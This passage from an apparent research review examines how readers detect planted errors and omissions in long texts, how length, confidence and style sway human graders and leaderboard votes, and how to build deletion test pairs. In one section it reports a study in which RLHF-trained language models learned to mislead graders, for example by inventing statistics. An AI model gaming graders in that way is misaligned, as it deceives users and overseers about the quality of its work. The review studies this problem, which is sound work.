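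The researchers made the errors in two ways. For most texts, people with medical backgrounds took a patient's story from a medical exam question and wrote a wrong answer into it, either in the middle or at the end. In one example, a woman develops joint pain after a respiratory infection, and the note ends with her receiving methotrexate when the right drug was prednisone. The other texts were real hospital notes, in which medical students replaced a correct term with a similar but wrong one. Each of these errors had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

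Two doctors checked 569 texts from the test set, 51% of which contained an error. They judged whether each text had an error and, if so, identified the sentence that contained it.

| | Correct on whether there was an error | Also correct on which sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |

Doctor 1 looks clearly better than Doctor 2 at judging whether a note contains an error, but not at locating the error. The two columns differ because the doctors sometimes correctly flagged a flawed note but picked the wrong sentence. If half of the 569 texts contained errors, as in the full test set, Doctor 1 did this with about 27% of the flawed notes and Doctor 2 with about 9%. Yes-or-no scoring gives full credit for such a flag, even if the doctor never noticed the real error.

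The scores in the second column are also less impressive than they look. About 49% of the notes were sound, so a reader who passed every note would be right that often. A doctor who cleared every sound note could reach 66% by finding only a third of the errors. A doctor who reached 66% despite raising false alarms must have found more, but we can't tell how many from overall accuracy alone.

The doctors also knew that some notes contained errors and that part of their job was to find them, so MEDEC is more like the radiology experiment than like Biro's simulated inbox.

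### AI answers

Flaws in ordinary AI output are rarer, and nobody has listed them in advance. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, compared how well crowdworkers and language models picked out the low-quality texts among long AI outputs. The task was difficult for both, though the models did better overall. The standard was developers' judgment rather than a set of planted errors, so some of the crowdworkers' apparent misses may have been differences of opinion. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that inexpensive human grades can serve as the answer key for a machine judge.

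In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how the length of an answer affected whether readers detected planted errors. They paid 24 professionals from fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare $70 an hour to take part. Each participant read 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions, such as whether an argument depends on a certain assumption, and judged whether each answer was correct. The answers gave step-by-step reasoning followed by a yes-or-no conclusion.

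Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. A participant could therefore catch the error without solving the problem, by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow from the steps above it. Some did, and one wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

The researchers sorted the answers into three groups by length and estimated how accurately participants judged correct and wrong answers in each group. In the table below, the second column gives their accuracy on wrong answers. The third gives their false-alarm rate, which is 100% minus their accuracy on correct answers.

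| Length | Wrong answers rejected (95% interval) | Correct answers rejected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% (15–47%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% (12–28%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% (7–46%) |

With short answers, participants were no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a correct one. They did somewhat better with long answers and best with medium ones, where their sensitivity (d-prime) comes to about 1.0. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may work best because they give enough reasoning to engage readers but not enough to overwhelm them.

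The evidence for a sweet spot in length is weak. The researchers used different questions for each length instead of writing the same answer at three lengths. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three per length, so one unusually easy or hard question could change the result considerably. Their statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between participants, of whom there were only 24, so the true uncertainty may be larger than the reported intervals.

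The study also can't show what happens with a 2,000-word report, because its answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and even the "long" ones were about a paragraph. Every error was in the conclusion, where readers know to look, a few lines below the reasoning that contradicted it. In a long report, a false statement might be on page two and the evidence against it on page five. It is more certain that people accepted many conclusions that contradicted the reasoning in front of them, as Glenberg's students accepted neighboring sentences that contradicted each other.

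### Full-length papers and machine reviewers

Recent experiments with full-length documents have mostly tested machines. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 of the errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors planted in research papers.

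Those figures aren't directly comparable with the roughly 30% that human reviewers found at the BMJ, because the papers and errors were different and the machines made far more comments. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were justified. Systems that made more comments generally found more errors. A human reviewer who listed 51 objections to each paper would probably also have found more than two or three of the planted errors.

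Litvak's experience in making the errors is more useful for testing people. The models found his first batch too easily, so he also began deleting important passages, such as the explanation of how a study calculated its main measure. Every system missed the same seven of the final 100 errors, and all seven were omissions. In one case, he had removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly ask about this, but he didn't test any human reviewers. He may be too confident, given how many visible errors the BMJ's reviewers missed.

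### Which errors readers catch

Reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. In all three of Schroter's papers, the error they caught most often was biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Anyone trained to assess trials knows to check randomization. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about a study's context as ones editors shouldn't expect reviewers to catch. These are probably harder to check against a standard list, and catching them may require knowing what other researchers have done.

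Whether readers catch an error can depend on what they already know. A doctor who knows the right treatment will easily spot the methotrexate error, but most other people will miss it. Similarly, a grader who knows the trial in the phone-ban report will see at once if its result has been altered. Other graders will need a clue elsewhere in the text and must connect it to the altered result. Glenberg's results suggest that many readers won't make the connection even when the two passages are next to each other.

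Readers' expectations also affect how hard they look for errors. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010) summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals each read one of two versions of a trial report. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods higher in the positive one, though the methods were identical. The same error may therefore be easier to miss in a report that reaches a welcome conclusion.

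Less is known about how an error's location affects whether readers notice it, because most of these researchers didn't compare the same error in different places. Glenberg always put the contradiction in the last two sentences and varied how much text came before it. MEDEC's exam-based notes are better suited to the question, since their makers wrote versions with an error in the middle and versions with one at the end. For now, there is better evidence that surrounding text makes an error harder to notice than that readers tend to miss errors in a particular part of a document.

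The number of errors has a large effect on whether a reader notices any at all. Godlee's reviewers found about a quarter of the weaknesses. If every reviewer had a 25% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the share who found at least one of the eight would be

1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%

The actual share was close, at 84%, but the shortfall suggests that some reviewers were weaker than others. If the paper had contained a single error, with the same chance of being found, only 25% of reviewers would have noticed anything wrong. Readers can therefore reach the right overall verdict more easily in experiments that put eight or nine serious errors in one paper than when they judge a strong model's report, which may contain only one.

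## Length, fluency and confidence as substitutes for quality

A grader who finds nothing wrong with a long report still has to score it. Checking its claims could take an hour, but anyone can see at a glance that it is long, neatly laid out and confident. Surface cues like these can raise a grade without any improvement in content.

### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and a separate group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked a sample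 themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Tone the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, by crowdworkers' count | By the researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most there. Results were similar for statements that misrepresented the material in the request. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per tone, so their rates are rough, and they acknowledge that their marks may be biased. The crowdworkers' rates come from several times as many answers.

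Quality scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). That figure is harder to interpret because graders rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a good answer is naturally more persuasive than a bad one.

Asking graders to score accuracy separately may not solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a model's answer to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly called these answers irrelevant but also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that graders form a general impression early and then mark individual errors to match it.

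### Explanations and sources

An explanation can also make an answer seem more reliable than it is. In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of AI answers that came with the model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

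A grader who feels surer that an answer is right will presumably tend to score it higher, though confidence and grades are different measures. Length doesn't always make errors harder to catch, and Friedman and colleagues found no steady trend in their small experiment.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from an imaginary AI system called Theta. Each participant saw both right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and with and without clickable sources.

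Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta whether it was right or wrong, which is closer to making them less strict than making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Sources did help people tell the difference, since they relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. But people also rated an answer's justification more highly when the answer came with sources, an explanation or both. A grader who gives credit for citations without opening them is using them as a surface cue.

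Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Some readers therefore notice contradictions, although many of Glenberg's students missed them. The AI systems had produced the contradictions naturally, so the contradictory explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

### What voters on leaderboards reward

Public leaderboards offer far more data. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site's operators have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and, most recently, Arena. They rank the models using Bradley-Terry, a standard method for scoring contestants from the results of paired contests.

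In 2024 the operators began adjusting the scores for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the method, which estimates the chance that model A beats model B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ is the weight that voters give to that feature. A computer finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes at once, and the site then ranks the models by β alone.

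For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths. An answer of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their weights are comparable.

Length had a weight of 0.249, and no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. If the rescaling makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's would win about 56% of votes. That advantage is modest on any single vote, but a model that always writes long answers gets it repeatedly.

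| Model | Rank, unadjusted | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Longer answers usually have more formatting, so the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. If a study adjusts for only one surface cue, its estimate for that cue can therefore include the effects of others.

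Users of a second leaderboard preferred longer answers even more clearly. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for style moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought.

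Cheerful answers also tend to win. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That figure doesn't control for model strength or answer length. In the full regression, tone had much less weight than length, and emojis had almost none.

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style adjustment, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The search ranking is the most relevant to research reports because it compares models that look things up. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so in August 2025 the operators made the unadjusted search ranking the default while they studied the difference.

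In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an existing chat, and found two new biases in them. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. A separate ranking for AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as file downloads, retries and expressions of disapproval, not only preference votes.

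### Training on human approval

Surface cues do more damage when developers use grades for training, because the model can learn to produce whatever raises its grades. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary preference training (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) by comparing how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after it.

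In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five graders, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers trained two versions of the model, one with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes.

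In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human judgments to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They used this as a stand-in for human approval because graders in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests.

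| Training signal | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Change in share of all answers accepted | Graders' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

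The share of answers that were actually correct barely changed. Graders accepted more answers because the wrong ones had become more convincing.

Training made the graders less able to tell right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If they had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more right answers too. With the Chatbot Arena votes, acceptances rose by 9.4 points and the error rate by 7.4. Accepting an extra wrong answer raises the error rate, and accepting an extra right one lowers it. So if the share of correct answers stayed the same, wrong answers account for (9.4 + 7.4) / 2 = 8.4 points of the increase in acceptances and right answers for only 1.0. In programming, almost all the extra acceptances were wrong programs. With the judgments of similar arguments, graders accepted fewer right answers than before.

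The answers that fooled graders often had the features of careful work. In one case the trained model invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a grader wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The models' arguments for wrong answers were also more consistent after training. Before training, a model might start by defending one option and end up defending the other, which graders noticed. Kim and colleagues' later finding about inconsistencies helps explain why this matters, since readers use contradictions as one warning sign of a wrong answer.

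When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models gave more correct answers and misled graders far less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from training itself. The experiment used small models that are now several generations old, and the graders had too little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. The results are therefore better evidence about hurried graders than about experts who spend an hour on each comparison.

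Commercial developers have since tuned models for human preference too. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The model's rank fell when LMArena adjusted for style and sentiment. Part of its appeal to voters therefore seems to have come from its style and tone, though this does not show that its answers were wrong.

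### A grader with two weights

A grader can notice that one answer is better and still choose the other. To see how, suppose that a grader's impression of an answer is

impression = a·s + b·f + noise

Here s is the answer's substance, meaning how good its content is, and f is its surface appeal. The weights a and b are how much the grader's impression rises with one unit of each. The noise is random variation in the grader's judgment, with standard deviation σ. The grader chooses the answer that makes the better impression, so the chance of choosing the careful answer over a weaker one is

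P = Φ((a·Δs + b·Δf) / (σ√2))

Δs is the careful answer's advantage in substance, and Δf is its advantage in surface appeal, which is negative if the weaker answer looks better. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, with Φ(0) equal to 50%. The √2 accounts for the separate noise in the grader's judgment of each answer.

As an illustration, let a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and σ = 1. These numbers are not estimates from any study.

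| Comparison | Δs | Δf | Chance of choosing the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer against weaker one, equal appeal | 1 | 0 | 58% |
| Careful answer against better-looking weaker one | 1 | −1 | 44% |
| Better-looking careful answer against weaker one | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| Same content, first answer looks better | 0 | 1 | 64% |

This grader responds to substance, but an advantage of only 0.6 units in surface appeal offsets a deficit of one unit in substance. If the weaker answer's advantage in surface appeal is any larger, the grader will usually choose it.

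If graders share a preference for answers that look good, adding more graders can make the result worse, because averaging removes their random errors but not the shared preference. Averaging the impressions of 25 such graders, each with independent noise, cuts σ from 1 to 0.2. The careful answer's chance of being preferred then rises from 58% to 86% when the two answers look equally good, but falls from 44% to 24% when the weaker one looks better.

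Creating test pairs by deleting material from a report can make graders look better than they are, because the intact version is also longer. In the model, if that extra length is worth one unit of surface appeal, a grader who ignores substance completely (a = 0) will still choose the intact report 64% of the time, so test pairs need matching lengths.

### When length and clarity are real merits

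People who prefer longer or better-organized answers aren't necessarily making a mistake, because extra length can add useful content and organization can make it easier to find. For example, one report on phone bans may be longer than another because it describes a trial that found no effect, and a heading may help readers find that description.

LMSYS acknowledges that its data come from ordinary votes and that longer answers may really be better, for example when a model writes out its reasoning. In that case, adjusting for length takes away credit the model deserves. The same applies to Scale AI's adjustment for loading time. The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh because of that adjustment alone. Such versions are slower, but Scale AI also found that they did better on difficult questions.

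The two-weight model gives a rough idea of how large this mistake could be. Suppose each unit of surface appeal tends to come with r units of substance that the models' overall strengths don't account for. A regression on votes will then estimate the weight on surface appeal as roughly b + a·r instead of its true value, b. If a, the weight on substance, is 0.3 and r is 0.5, a grader who gives surface appeal no weight will seem to give it a weight of 0.15.

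Confidence is especially hard to separate from content. "The ban reduced bullying" is a stronger claim than "the ban may have reduced bullying", and the evidence may support only the weaker one. Cautious language also isn't always a sign of care. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to be cautious, the share of answers that refused the request rose from 3.5% to 24%. One model, asked for a sloe gin recipe, replied that it didn't know much about making it. Graders were right to give answers like that low scores for quality, although the researchers left refusals out when they compared how often graders noticed errors.

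To measure bias, a study has to keep the claims, evidence, reasoning and stated degree of certainty the same and change only the surface. Editing a finished text is safer than asking a model for a new answer in a different style, because a new answer will usually also differ in content. To measure sensitivity to content, the study has to change the content and keep length, layout and tone the same. Either way, graders need the same question, instructions and time for both versions, and the researchers should randomize which version appears on the left and make both load at the same speed.

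Researchers also need to decide in advance whether ease of reading counts as quality. If it does, a grader is right to prefer the better organized of two reports with identical content. Padding a report with repetition is a clearer case, because it adds reading time but no information. A grader who scores the padded version higher is rewarding length itself.

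## Making test pairs by deletion

Deleting a point from a text gives a tester two versions and an exact record of how they differ. Cutting the passage takes seconds. Most of the work is making sure that the point mattered, that it doesn't appear elsewhere in the text, and that the edited version doesn't look edited.

Fox and colleagues document each stage of this work for their benchmark of clinical notes. They built their pairs to test machine judges, but the same method can produce pairs for testing people.

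### Listing the points

The tester first lists the claims in the intact version, one per line. A compound entry such as "the trial's design and results" makes it unclear which passages to delete. Fox and colleagues blame many of their failed deletions on compound targets, such as one that covered a patient's whole surgical and medical history.

The researchers took their lists of facts from transcripts of the consultations, since a note should record what the doctor and patient said. A language model extracted the facts, each with a short supporting quotation, and further model calls checked the list for unsupported facts, trivia and gaps. On 27 consultations that the researchers had written themselves, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the researchers' own lists. But its lists were nearly twice as long, with 42 required facts per consultation instead of 24. Many deletions from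 these longer lists would have been trivial, so the researchers then separated the facts that a note needs from those that only add context.

A research report has no transcript, but the tester can work from the report itself, because they can delete only points that the report makes.

The intact version also needs checking before anyone cuts it. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, had clinicians review 40 notes from one of the same collections. All 40 left out something they should have included, and 32 contained at least one unsupported statement. An intact version only has to be better than the edited one, but if it has a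 serious fault of its own, a grader who rightly marks it down will seem to have raised a false alarm. Fox and colleagues repaired their notes first, with 16 to 19 edits per note on average, and 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest check.

### Grading how much each point matters

Someone then has to decide how much worse the text would be without each point. To see how stable such decisions are, Fox and colleagues had two language models independently grade 171 details from the consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral. The models gave the same grade 66% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Those figures imply about 59% agreement by chance.

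Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with a fixed order of questions. If the error would plausibly change what a clinician does, remove a safety net or create a hidden risk, the detail is critical. If it does none of these but materially weakens the record, the detail is supporting. Any other detail is peripheral. A grader who is unsure between two grades chooses the lower one. With this rubric, two models gave the same grade to 591 of 683 details (87%), and kappa was 0.66.

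The rubric may not account for the whole rise in kappa from 0.18 to 0.66, because the models and the details also changed. The first comparison used successive generations of one model family, while the second used models from different families. The first was also harder because it matched details from separately written lists, and some of the matches were imperfect. When Fox and colleagues repeated the first comparison with the rubric, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, still much higher than 0.18.

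The rubric also made the models grade more severely. One model called 64% of a set of details critical with the rubric and 51% without it. A physician, one of the study's authors, graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades and matched them on 14 (kappa 0.55). The other six differed by one grade, but the physician called only three of the seven facts critical that the models had. Models can agree with each other about what is critical and still be stricter than a doctor.

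For a test of human graders, at least two experts should grade the points independently, and the first points deleted should be ones that all of them put in the top grade. For the phone-ban report, the experts could adapt the grading questions to ask whether a school board might decide differently without the point, whether the board would overlook a risk, and whether the report would be harder to defend. Leaving out the trial that found no effect might change the board's decision, but leaving out the month in which the trial began would probably have none of these effects.

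### Finding every place that makes the point

Important points tend to come up more than once. Fox and colleagues looked for 1,876 facts in 134 notes and found 1,791 of them, in 2,617 places. Overall, 32% of the facts appeared more than once. Among the details that the researchers had marked in advance as easy to get wrong, 52% of the critical ones and 61% of the supporting ones did.

One model made this map, and a second checked it and changed the entries for 23% of the facts. The map still missed some mentions. The researchers meant to leave exactly one mention of the deleted fact in 151 pairs, but a later check found more than one in 71 of them.

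A deleted fact can survive elsewhere in the text as a full restatement or only a fragment. In one failed deletion, the line "No clinical signs of pulmonary oedema today" still contained part of the removed fact. Restatements are easy to overlook because they are usually far from the original. In 55 of the 61 pairs where a full restatement survived, it was under a different heading from the deleted passage. Similarly, a research report that describes a trial in one paragraph may also mention it in the summary, a table, the conclusion and the list of references. Keyword searches will miss paraphrases, so someone has to read the whole text looking for the deleted point.

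The tester can remove every mention of the deleted content or deliberately leave one, but these are different tests. A report that still mentions the trial in its conclusion has lost less than one that never mentions it, so a grader may be right to treat the loss as minor. Under the rubric Han and colleagues use for research reports, required content earns credit wherever it appears, so a full restatement should get the same credit for coverage as the original passage.

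Fox and colleagues' evaluation set has 150 complete removals, 86 that leave a fragment and 57 that leave a restatement. For 45 facts, they made two edited versions with different amounts of trace, which shows how much the trace affects a judge. Complete removals are easier to interpret in a first test of human graders.

### Cutting the text and repairing the joins

Each edited version should lose exactly one point, even if that means cutting three passages. Deleting passages is safer than asking a model to rewrite the text without the point, because a rewrite can change other sentences.

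Fox and colleagues planned 277 pairs this way. In 104, deleting the mapped passages was enough. Another 65 needed small repairs to grammar or punctuation, such as changing "onset Sunday evening.; nausea settling." to "onset Sunday evening; nausea settling." In 77, a neighboring clause no longer made sense and also had to be deleted. In the remaining 31, the attempted repair failed an automatic check, so the researchers kept the plain deletion. Model fees for this step were $7.29, compared with $155.63 for mapping the facts and $33.92 for checking the results.

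Deleting a passage from a long report disrupts more of the surrounding text than deleting one from a clinical note. If the paragraph after the deleted trial begins "Other studies are more encouraging", "other" no longer refers to anything. If the introduction promises three trials and the report now describes two, a grader can catch the edit by counting. The pair would then test whether graders notice a contradiction, which is easier than noticing that something is missing. The tester should correct the count and the transition without adding new claims.

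### Checking the edited version

Only 71 of Fox and colleagues' 126 attempts at complete removal (56%) passed the final checks. Two models from different families did the checking, and another model call settled disagreements. Some of the 55 rejected versions failed more than one check.

| What the check required | Complete removals that failed |
|---|---|
| The fact is gone from the whole note | 29 |
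| The note reads naturally | 28 |
| No other fact has been lost | 18 |
| Every deleted passage stated the target fact | 15 |

Deletions that left a trace on purpose passed more often (114 of 151, or 75%), and most of the others were rejected because they read unnaturally. The researchers discarded all 92 rejected pairs instead of trying to fix them. At the 56% pass rate for complete removals, a tester who needs 20 would need to make about 36.

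A physician author read six of the rejected pairs and agreed with every rejection. With so few pairs, this shows at most that the checks weren't badly wrong.

In a test for human graders, the person who checks each deletion should know exactly what the tester deleted. They also need the whole edited text, because a trace of the deleted point could remain anywhere in it. In a related exercise, the same physician declined to judge one supposed omission because the materials showed only part of the note. But the checker shouldn't use the source document to decide whether the point is gone. When Fox and colleagues also gave their checking model the transcript, it rejected good deletions because the fact was still in the transcript.

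Someone who knows where the cut is will notice a slightly abrupt join that nobody else would, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the text reads naturally. It helps to have a second person read the edited version without being told about the deletion and mark anything that seems odd.

### When the grades don't change

If graders give the intact and edited reports the same average score, they may have missed the omission. There are at least two other explanations: the deleted point may still appear elsewhere in the report, or the report may not have needed it. The scores would be the same in all three cases, so the tester has to rule out the last two by other means.

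To check whether any trace of the deleted point remains, the tester can give the edited report to someone outside the test and ask a question that only that point answers, such as "Has any large trial found that a ban made no difference?" If the person can answer from the text, the point is still there. *Beyond Truncation* (2026), a study of when language models can safely leave text out, uses a similar standard, treating omitted material as recoverable if the text already shown entails it. Automatic tools for judging entailment rely partly on shared words, so a human reader should make the final decision.

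Before grading begins, experts should decide whether the report needed the deleted point. They can read both versions, with the deletion marked, and say independently whether the edited one is worse. The tester then drops any pair on which they disagree. Experts can reach reasonable agreement on such questions when they consider one fact at a time. In Gupta and colleagues' study, a second clinician rechecked 10 of the notes for facts that were wrongly missing, and agreement with the first reviewers' labels had a kappa of 0.61.

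After the test, the tester can also show graders the deleted passage and ask whether its absence should have lowered the score. Graders who say yes missed the omission or failed to act on it, while those who say no have a different view of what the report needs. The graders' answers are weaker evidence than the experts' earlier judgments, because people may be reluctant to admit that they missed something important.

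If graders don't lower the score for a small deletion, testing a much larger one helps show why. If they don't lower it even when an entire section of evidence is missing, they may not be reading the report, or the scale may be too coarse to show a change. If they lower it for the large deletion but not the small one, they are at least reading the report and using the scale, but they missed the small omission.

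Even then, a difference may exist that the test was too small to detect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of machine judges that check whether documents are up to date, set rules for this in advance. If the effect of deference to an official record was not statistically significant, the researchers would write that they had found "no evidence of deference", never that the judge doesn't defer. If they had fewer than ten distinct altered clauses, they would make no general claim. The second rule matters for human graders too, because a hundred people grading one pair of reports may reveal something about that pair but little about omissions in general. It also helps to state how large a difference the test could have detected, as Fox and colleagues do when they report that something made no difference.

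### Keeping length out of the result

Plain deletions also reward graders who simply prefer longer texts.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, ran into this problem with practicing attorneys. They had a model write legal work at three levels of quality, and the attorneys preferred the better of two pieces 66.9% of the time. But the better piece was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker piece in 300 comparisons to make it longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the attorneys to judge these comparisons again. The attorneys had originally preferred the excellent piece in 70.3% of them, but preferred it in 43.7% after the change.

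If being longer helps a piece as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changed, the two results can be split into a part due to length (L) and a part due to everything else (Q):

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the attorneys' original advantage over guessing was associated with length. The estimate for Q is imprecise (95% interval 0.7 to 13.2). The new pieces may have been better as well as longer, since a model with more space can add useful analysis. Yang and colleagues therefore don't treat all of L as bias.

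*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) supports their caution. Six machine judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, but those answers also covered more of what the rubric required. Writers whose answers were 2.3 times as long as others' scored no better overall.

Deletion pairs can separate the effects of length and content more cleanly because most of the text stays the same. The tester needs two more versions of the report.

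In the first, neutral text of equal length replaces the deleted passage. The report no longer makes the deleted point but is as long as before, so a preference for length can't explain a lower grade. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses this control on the earlier turns of conversations with language models, repeating a neutral message until it matches the original in length. A human grader would notice the repetition, so the neutral text in a report has to be ordinary prose on the same topic that is true and harmless but has no bearing on the conclusion. It should also match the original in layout and number of citations, since these are surface cues too.

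In the second, the tester keeps the important point and deletes a redundant passage of the same length. The shorter report has lost no information, so its grade shouldn't fall. *REALHOP* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions that require several pieces of evidence, uses a similar control. It compares deleting needed evidence with deleting background text, mostly in whole sentences, and excludes any background that contains the evidence or the answer. A stricter version keeps only cases where the two deletions are close in length. Deleting text at random would be a poorer control for human graders, because it could remove something important.

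The intact report and the one without the redundant passage form a control pair, and the tester should confirm that they are equally good. For *Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of automatic scores for translations, two professionals for each language pair judged whether versions of a translation were equal in quality. The researchers kept a pair of versions only if both professionals said yes, and rejected 92 of 1,851. Some standards treat redundancy as a fault. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), experts scored it separately from quality, and a grader who follows such a scheme should give the shorter report a slightly higher grade. Before grading starts, the tester has to decide whether the shorter report should get the same grade or a slightly higher one.

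### A worked example

Imagine a 1,500-word report that recommends banning phones in a school district. The tester makes five other versions of it.

For the small deletion, the tester removes a 25-word sentence saying that the most favorable study lasted only one term. For the medium deletion, the tester removes the trial that found no effect, which takes up an 85-word paragraph and a 15-word clause in the summary. The trial's entry in the reference list is also removed but isn't included in the word count. For the large deletion, the tester removes all the contrary evidence, including that trial, for a total of 300 words.

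The other two versions are the length controls. In one, the tester replaces the two passages about the trial with 100 words about when smartphones became common. In the other, the tester keeps those passages and deletes a 100-word paragraph near the end that repeats the summary.

Suppose the intact report deserves 80 out of 100, and experts agree in advance that the three deletions should lower its grade by 2, 8 and 24 points. A perfectly sensitive grader takes off those amounts. A second grader ignores content and takes off 8 points for every 100 words missing. A third gives equal weight to content and length. These grades are invented, and in a real test each would be an average over many graders.

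| Version | Words | Sensitive grader | Grader who follows length | Grader influenced by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,500 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Small deletion | 1,475 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Medium deletion | 1,400 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Large deletion | 1,200 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Trial replaced with neutral text | 1,500 | 72 | 80 | 76 |
| Redundant paragraph deleted | 1,400 | 80 | 72 | 76 |

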